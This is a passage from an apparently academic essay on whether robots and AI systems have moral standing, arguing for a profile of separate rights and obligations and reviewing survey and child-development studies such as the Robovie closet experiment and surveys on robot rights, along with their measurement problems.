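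They also argue directly against basing personhood on a single property such as consciousness or rationality. The river cannot consent to a dam or refuse one, so rational autonomy does not explain its legal status. If a woman's will names her generative ghost as executor of her estate, the ghost needs to be competent, consistent and faithful to her values, but being conscious would not affect how well it did the job.

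These examples count against the idea that one property grounds all these rights and duties, but each could still have its own grounds. The ghost may qualify to carry out a will because it is competent, while a claim not to be hurt depends on being able to suffer.

*Artificial Persons* also avoids disputes about consciousness, but it uses Rawls's conception of the person, which does not make personhood depend on a community's decision. Rawls described persons as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims". A person's claims carry weight because that person makes them, so other people do not have to grant them first.

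### A theory of institutions

A community can wrong a being by ignoring its moral claims, so those claims cannot depend entirely on the community assigning them. The pragmatic view therefore makes more sense as a theory of institutions, about how communities distribute rights and duties and how they could do it better.

Leibo and colleagues would reject this reading. They think unwritten norms create moral persons much as written laws create legal ones. This may be a good account of how people come to treat something as a person, but it does not settle whether they are right to do so.

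Many questions about robots are for institutions to decide, such as whether an AI agent may sign a lease and how much insurance it needs. It can therefore help to draw up two profiles of the same entity, one for its moral rights and obligations and one for those its community has assigned. A trading agent that feels nothing and understands no moral reasons could have many legal duties and no moral standing without anyone having wronged it. But if Mule can suffer and the law lets its owner overheat it for fun, the law is failing to protect a claim that Mule already has.

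The digital elder is harder to classify, because the members of its community believe they owe care to the elder itself. If they all died, nobody would be left to assign the elder any rights. A stranger who then deleted it would wrong it only if it had a claim that never depended on the community.

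## How people judge the standing of robots, humans and animals

Psychologists have been studying how people think about robots since at least the 1990s. Their findings show what people believe about robots, but most people in a society can be wrong about what robots are like and what anyone owes them. The findings matter more on the pragmatic view of personhood, but even then they describe only what the respondents thought at the time. Nearly all the respondents lived in North America, and some were judging robots that are now more than twenty years old.

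The findings matter to the profile view because people themselves may or may not think of moral standing as a set of separate rights and obligations. A single score would describe someone's view of a robot well if her answers about its rights all rose and fell together. It would hide a belief that people must treat the robot fairly but may also sell it. Only studies that measure several rights or obligations separately can distinguish these cases, and many studies measure only overall concern.

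### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) asked about several rights in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, individually spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that talked to them about coral reefs, asked for help moving a ball, asked for a hug and played I Spy. Another experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess, then said it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

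Two people in the next room controlled Robovie's movements and speech, because no robot in 2012 could have behaved this way by itself. When an interviewer later mentioned that another child had suspected this, 81 per cent of the children disagreed. Their answers are therefore about a robot that could act by itself, as Robovie appeared to.

Each child then had a 50-minute interview. The table gives the percentage of children who gave each answer.

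| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie was right that ending its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should have a vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| Robovie should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |

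For comparison, 98 per cent of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and none objected to putting a broom there. Robovie falls about halfway between the two on this question. But most children sided with Robovie on fairness and very few did on ownership, so no single position between a person and a broom describes their view of the robot.

A child may object to putting Robovie in the closet because the robot is expensive or because the laboratory's rules forbid it. Kahn and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that the act would still be wrong in a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and give a reason based on Robovie's welfare or fairness to Robovie. Thirty-one per cent passed. Only 74 per cent passed when the question was about a person, so the test probably misses some genuine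 moral judgements, and 31 per cent looks less low compared with 74 per cent than with 98 per cent.

The 88 per cent figure does not show that most children thought Robovie had a general right to fair treatment. Robovie was playing a game whose rules give each player a turn, so the children may have thought it had a claim to its turn because it was a player. Moral standing does not include special claims of this kind. Such a claim may explain why so many children favoured fair treatment for Robovie, although philosophers disagree about whether we owe it even to dogs.

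The youngest children combined rights in a way that few adults would. Of the 30 nine-year-olds, 16 would have let Robovie vote in a presidential election, but only 4 said that a person could not own it. So at least 12 would have given Robovie a vote without ruling out that a person could own it. They may have known little about elections, but their answers show that someone can ascribe rights one at a time without checking whether those rights are consistent.

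### Why the seller matters

The interview also included a story in which Earth has no humans, only robots like Robovie. Aliens arrive and store Robovie in a warehouse for a few years. They then make it their servant and finally sell it to other aliens or, in another ending, crush it for recycling. Seventy-two per cent of the children objected to the storage, 72 per cent to the servitude, 63 per cent to the sale and 79 per cent to the crushing.

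Although 63 per cent of the children objected to the aliens' sale, only 11 per cent had said that a person cannot sell Robovie, so at least 52 per cent objected to the aliens' sale without having ruled out a sale by a person. A human's right not to be sold holds against every possible seller. Children who thought Robovie had such a right should have objected to both sales, and those who thought it had no protection at all should have objected to neither. We therefore cannot take either 11 or 63 per cent as the share who believed in "a right not to be sold".

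The wording may explain part of the gap. The interviewers asked whether a person *can* sell Robovie, but for the aliens they asked whether it was *all right* to do so. In Hohfeld's terms, "can" may have made children think of a power, and "all right" of a claim. For example, a man can sell a watch he promised his grandfather he would keep, and the buyer will own it, but the sale is still wrong.

However, in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) asked children whether it was "all right" or "not all right" to own and sell a small robot they had just met, and only 2 out of 60 said it was not. Shen's robot was much simpler than Robovie seemed to be, so the comparison is imperfect, but wording alone probably does not explain a gap of 52 points.

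Children may also have objected because the aliens had neither built nor bought Robovie. Most people think a breeder may sell a puppy but a stranger who finds it may not. The stranger would wrong the puppy's owner. But the story leaves no humans on Earth to own Robovie, so a child who objected for this reason may have thought Robovie belonged to itself.

Kahn and colleagues removed the humans from the story so that children would not consider human interests. Perhaps some children thought that Robovie had a weak claim not to be sold, and that what people gain from buying and selling robots overrode it. The aliens also wanted something from Robovie, but children may care less about what aliens want. The aliens had also locked Robovie up and put it to work before selling it, which would make the sale look worse. A version of the story in which the aliens had built Robovie and treated it well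 would help to separate these explanations.

### A robot, a pet, a person and a phone

Shen's experiment comes closer than any of the others to measuring whole profiles. It also lets us compare a robot's rights with a dog's, which the Robovie interviews do not, because the interviewers did not ask whether a pet may have an owner. The 120 participants were aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15. Half of them spent about eight minutes with Momo, a commercially available toy robot about 30 centimetres tall, with an iPhone for a head and no hidden operator. A visitor then asked Momo the same question five times, got the wrong answer each time, and hit it on the head with a book. Momo said it had lost some of its memory.

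Shen asked about hitting, owning and selling, and experimenting on each of Momo, a human, a pet and a basic mobile phone. The experiments would test a new kind of wave that doctors might use instead of X-rays. In pilot interviews, nearly all the children had said it was fine to experiment on people who volunteered, so the final question specified that the human had not agreed. The children evidently thought a person could waive the right not to be experimented on.

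The table gives the percentage of children in the robot group who said that each act was not all right.

| | Owning and selling, age 8–9 | Owning and selling, age 14–15 | Experimenting, age 8–9 | Experimenting, age 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pet | 3 | 7 | 90 | 67 |
| Momo | 7 | 0 | 55 | 3 |
| Phone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Almost everyone accepted that people may own pets but objected strongly to hitting them. Someone can therefore accept that people may own and sell a robot without seeing it as a mere object, so Robovie's low scores on ownership seem to be weaker evidence that people dismissed its moral standing.

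For hitting, Shen used the same strict test as Kahn and colleagues. About nine in ten of the younger children passed it for Momo, not significantly fewer than for a human or a pet, but they rated hitting Momo about one point less serious on a nine-point scale. In Timmer's terms, the younger children seem to have included the same protection in the content of Momo's bundle as in a human's, but given it less weight. However, the group had only 30 children, so the study could have missed a modest difference in content.

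Among the older children, about 43 per cent passed the test for hitting Momo, but only 3 per cent objected to experimenting on it. They may have thought that the visitor hit Momo in anger, while the scientists had a good reason for experimenting. If so, the two questions differ in how justified the act seemed, as well as in which right is at stake.

The other half of the participants met the same program on an iPhone, without the robot's body. Only about four in ten of the younger children passed the strict test when asked about hitting this version, and 27 per cent said that it had a right not to be experimented on, compared with 69 per cent for the robot. The program's abilities to converse and show emotion were the same in both versions. Participants may not have seen hitting an iPhone as hitting Momo, or having a body may make a machine easier to sympathise with.

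Shen concluded that the children gave the robot its own combination of moral features. They did treat the components separately, but Momo's profile was mostly a weaker version of a pet's. Momo was ahead only on owning and selling, by 7 per cent to 3, a difference of one child. A robot's profile would conflict with a dog's only if people put the robot clearly ahead on something. Blame is the more likely example, but a vote and a wage are also possible, since a third or more of the children would have given these to Robovie and probably few would give them to a dog.

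### Robot dogs and toy bears

Comparisons that use only an overall measure of moral standing are less informative. Gail Melson and colleagues (2009) had children spend time with AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, and with a live dog. According to Kahn and colleagues, the children granted moral standing to AIBO 76 per cent of the time and to the live dog 86 per cent of the time. The small gap is hard to interpret because the questions included whether it was OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. Kahn, who had also worked on that study, later pointed out with his colleagues that a child could give the same answers about an expensive computer because destroying it would be wasteful. In that case, the obligation not to destroy AIBO would not be owed to AIBO.

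By contrast, a 2003 study of AIBO's owners found that in more than 3,000 posts on internet forums, 60 per cent mentioned that AIBO had mental states, but only 12 per cent ascribed moral standing to it. The researchers counted a post as ascribing moral standing if it said that AIBO had rights, deserved respect or was to blame for something, so they put claims and obligations in one category. Owners also chose what to write about, so a post that didn't mention AIBO's moral standing did not necessarily deny it.

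Older participants generally grant robots less moral standing. Shen reports that the figure for AIBO was 86 per cent among children aged 7 to 9 and 64 per cent among those aged 13 to 15. In a 2010 experiment by Rachel Severson with a robot dinosaur called Pleo, 42 per cent of 7-year-olds and 52 per cent of 10-year-olds thought that hitting it violated a moral obligation, compared with 12 per cent of adults. These were different people studied at one time, so the children might not have become as dismissive as the adults when they grew up, a possibility Severson herself raised.

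Young children might only have been pretending, as they do when they put a teddy bear to bed. Severson checked by asking children whether they had to pretend that Pleo could, for example, feel someone touching it. Kahn and colleagues say that the answers showed pretence about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo. Shen says instead that the children reported little pretence about anything, and no more about the stuffed animal than about Pleo. On Shen's account, the children were giving their actual beliefs, and the method probably did not pick up their tendency to pretend. Those results are still some evidence that the children were sincere, but weaker evidence than if the test had detected pretence about one toy and not the other.

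In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom tried to test children's sincerity by making them give something up to be generous. They gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens at a time, which the children could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. The children gave significantly less to the rock than to the boy or the robot, and no other difference was statistically significant. Some children gave tokens even to the rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching and they wanted to look generous.

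### Agency, experience and blame

A 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner may explain why people treat the components of a robot's moral standing differently. They asked people to judge the minds of more than a dozen beings, including humans of different ages, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, God and a robot. According to Reinecke and colleagues, these judgements involved two sets of capacities. "Agency" covers abilities such as self-control, memory and planning, while "experience" covers feelings such as fear, hunger and pleasure. Participants thought that beings with more agency deserved more blame for what they did, and that beings with more experience deserved more protection from harm.

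This finding is close to premise 2 of the argument for the profile view, which says that different components rest on different grounds, but it describes only what people think. Participants also gave the robot some agency but little experience. If their other judgements followed the same pattern, they would blame a robot more than they protected it. But the study found only that the judgements are correlated, so people may also credit something with self-control because they already want to blame it.

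Reinecke and colleagues used the same distinction to compare 116 children, aged 4 to 13, with 156 adults. Each participant heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground or called Drew a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The table shows average ratings from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, rated by children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
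| Agency, rated by adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, rated by children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, rated by adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it hurt Drew, rated by children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much it hurt Drew, rated by adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The adults thought the robot could plan and remember much better than a toy bear but could feel no more than the bear could. The robot they described resembles Nurse, the imaginary hospital robot that acts for moral reasons and has no experiences. They also thought it suffered no more than the bear. Adults who attributed more experience to Drew thought he suffered more, but attributing more agency to him made no clear difference.

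The adults still wanted to punish the boy who attacked the robot. Their punishment ratings were only about 0.4 points lower than when he attacked another boy, although they thought the robot was hardly hurt. They may have been thinking of the robot's owner, or of what such behaviour shows about the boy. Kant would have condemned the boy for similar reasons without granting the robot any standing. Punishment ratings are therefore a poor measure of what people think we owe a robot.

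In another experiment, 148 children aged 5 to 10 said whether it was okay to treat Drew this way. The older they were, the more acceptable they found it when Drew was a robot, compared with when he was a boy, and the less they thought the robot could feel. Both the experience and the agency they attributed to Drew predicted their answers, but experience was the stronger predictor. Reinecke and colleagues think asking whether the act is okay tests moral standing better than asking how much it hurt, since someone can believe that a being suffers without caring. They say they cannot tell whether the children thought the robot mattered for its own sake.

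Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, tested whether people would blame a robot for losing them money. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with the robot, Robovie, and did a scavenger hunt. Robovie then miscounted what the student had found, so the student did not get a $20 prize. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65 per cent later said that Robovie was at least partly to blame, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

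We do not blame a dog that knocks over the finishing post in a race, so people may hold robots more accountable than dogs. But the students had just lost $20 and had someone to argue with, so their blame may only have expressed frustration, as swearing at a printer does. Accusing Robovie of lying is stronger evidence, because a liar has to know the truth. It suggests that those students thought Robovie had an obligation to report the score honestly. A student who only thought that Robovie had miscounted could have called it "to blame" just for causing the loss, as a loose cable is to blame for a power cut.

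Kneer, a philosopher who has studied how people attribute guilty states of mind to robots, worries that blaming a machine may let its owners, users or designers escape some of the blame they deserve. People who hold a robot "at least partly" to blame can still blame others too, but a manufacturer would benefit if customers directed their anger at the robot.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, found that a robot's moral abilities, as well as its feelings, affect how much people protect it. The 2007 study might lead one to expect moral abilities to affect blame and feelings to affect protection. The researchers showed 1,163 American adults pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The descriptions varied at random on 7 features out of a list of 11, so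 the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

People were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that did not do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions in others 18, cooperating with humans 18, and having a humanlike body rather than no body 16. Trying to avoid damage, which one might take as a sign of pain, added only 12 points, and autonomy 11.

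Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and care more about machines that seem friendly. Another possible reason is the idea behind Warren's principle of agents' rights, that being a moral agent is itself grounds for protection. But kindness also affects how people feel about other humans, and few would say that an unkind woman has a weaker right not to be assaulted. The participants may have been choosing the being they liked better.

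This experiment measured overall concern through a single outcome, the wrongness of harm, so it could not show whether moral judgement strengthens a robot's claim to make its own decisions more than its claim not to be hurt. Participants also had to choose one being from every pair, even if they thought it was fine to harm both. The percentages therefore show which features people rank higher, not how many people think harming an AI is wrong.

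### What adults would grant a conscious AI

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about a wider range of components. They surveyed 825 adults, chosen to represent the American public, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a point of view, which includes perceiving and feeling. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had it was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers. For 2100, the median estimates were 60 and 70 per cent.

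Everyone then had to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. This removes some of the doubt in the Robovie study, where a child might have denied Robovie a right only because she thought it could not feel. A strong majority of both groups agreed that such a system should have responsibilities, such as being honest, treating others well and being accountable for its actions. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have protections, such as legal protection and being cared for like a pet. Freedom to run its own affairs, free expression, citizenship and the vote were among the least popular. Rights to energy and software updates were also among the least popular, with support from 49 per cent of the public and 35 per cent of the researchers.

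This profile is nearly the reverse of an infant's. It also resembles the "sanctionability without suffrage" that Leibo and colleagues suggest for AI agents. Both Kahn's undergraduates and these respondents were more willing to hold a machine accountable than one would expect if people thought of standing as a single scale with robots near the bottom.

The support for responsibilities may partly be a wish for safe products. Most people would want a conscious AI to be honest, much as they want a car to have good brakes, but they need not believe that the AI would owe anybody the truth. Support for accountability is harder to explain this way, but it could reflect a hope that somebody will pay for any damage. Fear may also have lowered support for rights, since 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

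The survey was published in 2025, but respondents answered it in May 2024. People have since had more than two years of experience with newer AI systems, which could have changed their views in either direction. The contrast between duties and political rights may last longer than the exact percentages, because Dreksler and colleagues report that several studies since 2020 found a similar pattern.

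Respondents supported protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience much less than protecting animals or the environment. Their support was closer to that for protecting businesses. Both groups were also divided over whether to protect such systems for their own sake. Many respondents therefore seem to have believed that a machine could feel pleasure and pain and should be held responsible for its actions, but were unsure whether it would have any moral standing in the narrow sense.

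## Problems in counting and measuring the components

Someone might compare two beings by counting the rights in each one's profile. Survey researchers do something similar when they add up a person's answers about several rights. Both have to decide what counts as one component and what it means for a component to be high or low.

### One relation with two entries

By correlativity, a dog's right not to be beaten and people's obligation to the dog not to beat it are a single component. A profile counts it only once if it lists just the claims an entity holds and the obligations it bears. But if Nurse, the imaginary hospital robot, can have obligations, its obligation to a patient is also the patient's claim against Nurse. Both profiles should include this component, so adding up the profiles of everyone on the ward would count it twice.

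Some statements about how people must treat a being differ in meaning even though they look like duplicates. "Nobody should be cruel to robots" could describe an obligation owed to the robots, to their owners or to nobody in particular. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,270 Americans about 11 possible rights, with the wording varied at random. Some statements were rules for people, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots", while others said that robots should have a right. Support for protecting robots from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement mentioned a right.

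Lima and colleagues suggest that people rejected cruelty to robots but did not think that giving robots a right was a reasonable response. A person can consistently hold both views. The researcher Kate Darling has proposed protecting social robots by law because people who are cruel to them may become cruel to other people, and someone can agree with her without thinking that robots have any claim. If we treated the two wordings as equivalent, we would credit that person with a belief she doesn't hold.

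### One liberty or five

Liberty can be counted as a single right, or as separate rights to move about, speak, worship, meet others and choose one's work. Suppose a dog has claims not to be hurt and not to be killed, and a robot has only liberty. The dog has more rights than the robot if liberty counts as one right, but fewer if it counts as five. Claims multiply even faster because each one holds against a particular person. An infant therefore has a separate claim against each person alive not to be assaulted.

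Survey researchers have to decide what counts as one right. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) lists 20 rights, mostly from human rights treaties, and splits one treaty article into a right to vote and a right to stand for office. Lima and colleagues instead treated the right "to sue and be sued" as one right, although being able to sue is a power and being open to lawsuits means that other people have a power. Respondents who wanted robots to answer for damage but never to take anyone to court could not express that view.

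We could count two rights separately whenever a being could have one without the other. This would separate voting from standing for office, since an American can vote at 18 but cannot become president until 35. But it would also separate the right to speak in the morning from the right to speak in the afternoon. We could instead count rights that share a basis as one right, but then the count would depend on a disputed theory of what each right is based on.

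Comparing beings component by component avoids most of this trouble. Listing a component twice cannot change whether one being dominates another, because it only repeats a comparison. Splitting a component can reveal an existing conflict, for example if a dog has a stronger claim to roam and a robot has a stronger claim to speak. So if nobody is counting the rights, it is safer to divide them too finely than too coarsely.

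### Components that need each other

Suppose a robot damages a car and a court orders it to pay. If the robot cannot own anything, it cannot comply. A bankrupt driver cannot pay either, but he may earn money later. The robot might be able to repair the car instead, but only if its owner allows it. So a robot can owe compensation only if it has a right to own something or at least some control over its own work.

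Lima and colleagues also mention the idea of letting robots hold assets so that courts can seize those assets. Counting this right as a simple gain for the robot would be misleading, because its purpose is to make the robot easier to punish.

Dependence between components also limits which profiles are possible. Three unrelated components, each present or absent, give eight combinations. But if being paid and owing compensation both require ownership, only five remain: none of the three, ownership alone, ownership with either of the others, and all three. Survey respondents who give similar answers about wages and property may have noticed that a wage is useless to someone who cannot keep it. In that case, their answers would not show that the two rights have the same justification.

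A component can also matter more or less depending on the rest of the profile. De Graaf and colleagues separated voting from standing for office partly because the two might have different consequences for a robot that could copy itself. Such a robot could gain many votes by making copies, but only one copy could be mayor at a time.

### Four meanings of "level"

A profile records the level of each component, but "level" can mean at least four things. The table uses a crab's claim not to be hurt as an example.

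| Meaning of "level" | What a low level would mean for the crab |
|---|---|
| Scope | The claim covers being boiled alive but not being kept in a crowded tank |
| Stringency | A modest benefit to people is enough to override it |
| Confidence | It is doubtful whether crabs can feel pain, so the claim may not exist |
| Share of people who affirm it | Few people in a survey think crabs have such a claim |

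These four can vary independently. We might doubt that crabs feel anything and still think that, if they do, only a very good reason could justify boiling them alive. Few people in a society that mostly accepted slavery would have affirmed a slave's claim to freedom, but that did not make the claim weaker. Someone who gives the crab's claim a level of 0.3 without explanation could mean any of the four.

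Survey averages are also hard to interpret because they combine how many people agree with how strongly they agree. Lima and colleagues scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and the average for protection from cruel treatment was 0.17. That could happen if 83 per cent of people neither agreed nor disagreed and 17 per cent somewhat agreed, or if about 54 per cent strongly agreed and everyone else strongly disagreed. Either way, we would not know what respondents thought could justify cruelty to a robot, because a person can be certain that a right exists and still think it is easy to override.

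### Eleven rights, one at a time

Lima and colleagues reported a separate average for each right:

| Right | Average support (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Against cruel punishment and treatment | 0.17 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 |
| Copyright | −0.39 |
| Privacy | −0.58 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 |
| Nationality | −0.81 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 |
| To enter contracts | −0.86 |
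| Life | −0.96 |
| To hold assets | −0.98 |

People leaned towards protecting robots from cruelty but strongly opposed giving them a right to life. The average of all 11 figures, about −0.65, hides this difference and would suggest that people opposed robot rights in general.

The respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Lima and colleagues repeated the survey with 164 people chosen to match the American population by age, gender and region. The two groups put the rights in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

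The levels of support were less stable than this suggests. After answering, each person spent about a minute and a half reading one of four sets of cards and then answered again. Reading the set about legal persons that are not human, such as companies and the Whanganui River, raised average support by 0.41 points. Support for the rights to sue and to enter contracts rose by nearly 0.6, while support for protection from cruelty hardly changed.

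The cards were about legal personhood, and people do not think a being has to be a legal person before cruelty to it is wrong. This probably explains why the cards did not increase support for protecting robots from cruelty. Lima and colleagues think support had little room to rise because it was already positive, but it was only 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 2. If the first explanation is right, the cards changed what people thought about some components without affecting another, which would be hard to explain if each respondent had a single attitude to robots' standing.

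Changing the wording sometimes had as large an effect as the cards. Support for robots entering contracts was at least 0.46 standard deviations higher when the statement was that valid contracts can have robots as parties than with either of the other wordings. For the right to life, support was lower when the statement was worded as a rule for people than when it was worded as a right. This may be because "no one should be able to turn off" a robot leaves no exception for emergencies, whereas people may assume that a right can have exceptions. If so, the rule describes a stricter protection, and the two wordings do not measure the same thing.

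### Groups of rights

Other researchers have used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups survey items when people who rate one item high also tend to rate the others high. Each group corresponds to a "factor", and an item's "loading" shows how closely the item follows that factor.

De Graaf and colleagues surveyed 439 people, 200 from the United States, 97 from Europe and 142 from Asia. They rated each of the 20 rights from 1 to 7. A factor analysis sorted the rights into two groups. Thirteen "sociopolitical" rights, including voting, owning property, fair wages and not being terminated, had an average rating of 3.47. Six "robot rights" averaged 5.02. These were access to energy, updates and maintenance, developing new abilities, processing data, a fair trial and not being abused. The right to pursue happiness belonged about equally to both groups, so the researchers left it out.

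Protection from abuse is an odd fit in the same group as software updates. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people may have seen abuse as damage to someone else's property, and energy and updates as things a robot needs to work. A car also needs petrol and servicing, but nobody owes them to the car. If respondents were thinking this way, a high score for "robot rights" shows little about moral standing.

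It is also uncertain which group the right to a fair trial belongs to. In an earlier paper, also called *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) analysed only the 200 Americans and left this right out because it fitted neither group well enough. It grouped with the robot rights only when they analysed the larger sample and used a slightly looser rule for keeping items.

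The first factor explained 55 per cent of the variation in the answers and the second only 9 per cent, so people who favoured one right tended to favour the others too. Finding two factors therefore doesn't by itself show that people think of robots' standing as a profile. The researchers also sorted respondents into three groups by their views. The most favourable group gave robot rights an average of 6.21 and sociopolitical rights 5.31, while the least favourable gave them 3.32 and 1.84. People differed mainly in how much they would grant robots overall, but all three groups were more willing to grant robot rights, such as updates, than sociopolitical rights, such as voting. A single score can describe the overall difference between people fairly well, but it leaves out the difference between the two kinds of rights.

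### Rights, responsibilities and strong robots

Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) developed the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, which has items about obligations as well as rights. They found three factors, which they called rights, responsibilities and capabilities. The HRI Scale Database lists the scale's 30 items, which people rate on a seven-point scale. Nineteen concern rights, such as voting, serving on juries, having free time and marrying other robots. Five concern responsibilities, such as behaving honestly and respecting human life. The other six concern what engineers may build, for example "It is OK to create robots that can jump higher than any person can."

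Jumping high is neither a right nor an obligation, nor a plausible ground for either, and approving of robots that can do it is not a judgment about what anyone owes them. If all 30 answers were added up, a respondent who liked powerful machines but would grant them no rights could still get a middling total. The three parts therefore need separate scores, and the capabilities score does not belong in a profile of moral standing.

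The responsibilities score belongs there on the wide reading of moral standing, which includes the obligations an entity bears, and this scale usefully separates those from rights. However, the items in each part have similar wording. All five responsibility items begin "Robots have a responsibility to", and all six capability items begin "It is OK to create robots that". Some people tend to agree with a phrase when they see it again, so the wording may have helped to produce the three factors.

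Some of the rights overlap. Three items concern a robot's control over its own programming and only one concerns voting, so a respondent's opinion about programming has three times as much influence on the total as their opinion about voting. The scale measures willingness to give robots the rights of an adult citizen or worker, which is only one part of moral standing. None of the 19 items concerns suffering or cruelty, and an infant would score low on most of them, though people owe infants a great deal.

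Reviewers for the database gave the scale 85 per cent. They marked two criteria as unmet: that the final items should capture the construct as defined, and that there should be at least ten participants for every item in the initial set. The scale's stated aim was to measure attitudes to robots' entitlement to rights, but 11 of the 30 items are about something else, which may explain the first objection.

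### Six kinds of consideration

Banks and Bowman (2023), in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, developed a questionnaire that is closer to a profile. They based it on moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* lists three items for each of six factors: care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity and liberty. Under liberty, for example, a respondent judges whether a robot should be "freed from control by others". In three studies, Banks and Bowman found support for the six factors both when people judged robots in principle and when they judged a robot in a particular situation.

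A total for all 18 items would still be misleading. Suppose someone used the questionnaire for a toddler and for a robot that pilots ships, and each factor had a score from 1 to 7. These scores are invented:

| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity | Liberty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 26 |
| Robot pilot | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 26 |

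Two entities can have the same total number of rights and obligations even if a sailor should obey one and keep the other away from violent films. The total doesn't show which rights and obligations each one has.

Some items may not measure moral patiency even when we look at the factors separately. One authority item is that the robot should be obeyed. But passengers should obey a pilot mainly for their own safety, and they may have the same reason to obey a robot pilot that cannot be wronged. The care items cover conversation, opinions and goals, but not pain, so a dog might score lower on care than a talkative robot that feels nothing.

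*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* reports a factor analysis that reduced eight measures from earlier research to three dimensions: mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. Mind perception is about what AI systems are like, so it concerns a possible basis for rights rather than a right. A researcher who added it to practical consideration could not use the total to test whether people who attribute minds to AI systems also think we should treat those systems better.

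### What reliability does not show

Researchers often justify adding up answers by reporting a scale's reliability, usually as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* items,

*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total).

Alpha is high when people who give a high answer to one item tend to give high answers to the others. It would be 1 for these four imaginary respondents, who say on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they agree that a robot has each right:

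| | Not to be hurt | To a fair turn | Not to be owned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Carl | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Dina | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Each of the three items has a variance of 1.25 and the total has a variance of 11.25, so Cronbach's alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3.75/11.25) = 1. If all four people raised their answers about ownership by 3 points, the variances and alpha would stay the same, but support for not owning the robot would now equal support for not hurting it.

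In the Robovie study, children were asked about a humanoid robot sent into a closet. The scale had a reliability (alpha) of .89, even though 88 per cent of the children agreed that ending the robot's turn was unfair and only 11 per cent said that a person cannot sell it. A high alpha does not require similar levels of agreement across questions. The two are not completely independent with yes-or-no questions, because answers cannot vary much when nearly everyone gives the same one. The high alpha suggests that the total score compares children consistently, but it does not show that the total describes well how they see Robovie. A maths exam can also rank pupils reliably when the whole class does well on fractions and badly on geometry, but their teacher needs to see the separate marks.

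Alpha also rises with the number of items. If every pair of items correlates at .5 and all items have equal variance, alpha is .75 for 3 items and .95 for 19. De Graaf and colleagues' two groups of items had alphas of .95 and .88, but the first had 13 items and the second only 6. Adding several versions of one question to a scale can therefore make the scale look more reliable without covering any more components.

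### Whether an item means the same for a dog and a robot

To compare the profiles of a human, a dog and a robot, we need items that mean the same thing for all of them. De Graaf and colleagues reworded human and animal rights to suit robots. Food became energy, health became updates and maintenance, and education became new abilities. They replaced being killed with being "terminated indefinitely", because a robot that has been switched off may work as well as before when someone switches it back on.

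These translations are sensible, but the stakes may still differ. A dog that goes without food for a month dies, whereas a robot without power for a month may only need charging. People could therefore care equally about both but worry much less about the robot's energy supply. Using identical words does not solve the problem, because "it should not be switched off" makes no sense for a dog, and "it should not be left alone all day" describes a hardship for a dog but perhaps not for a robot.

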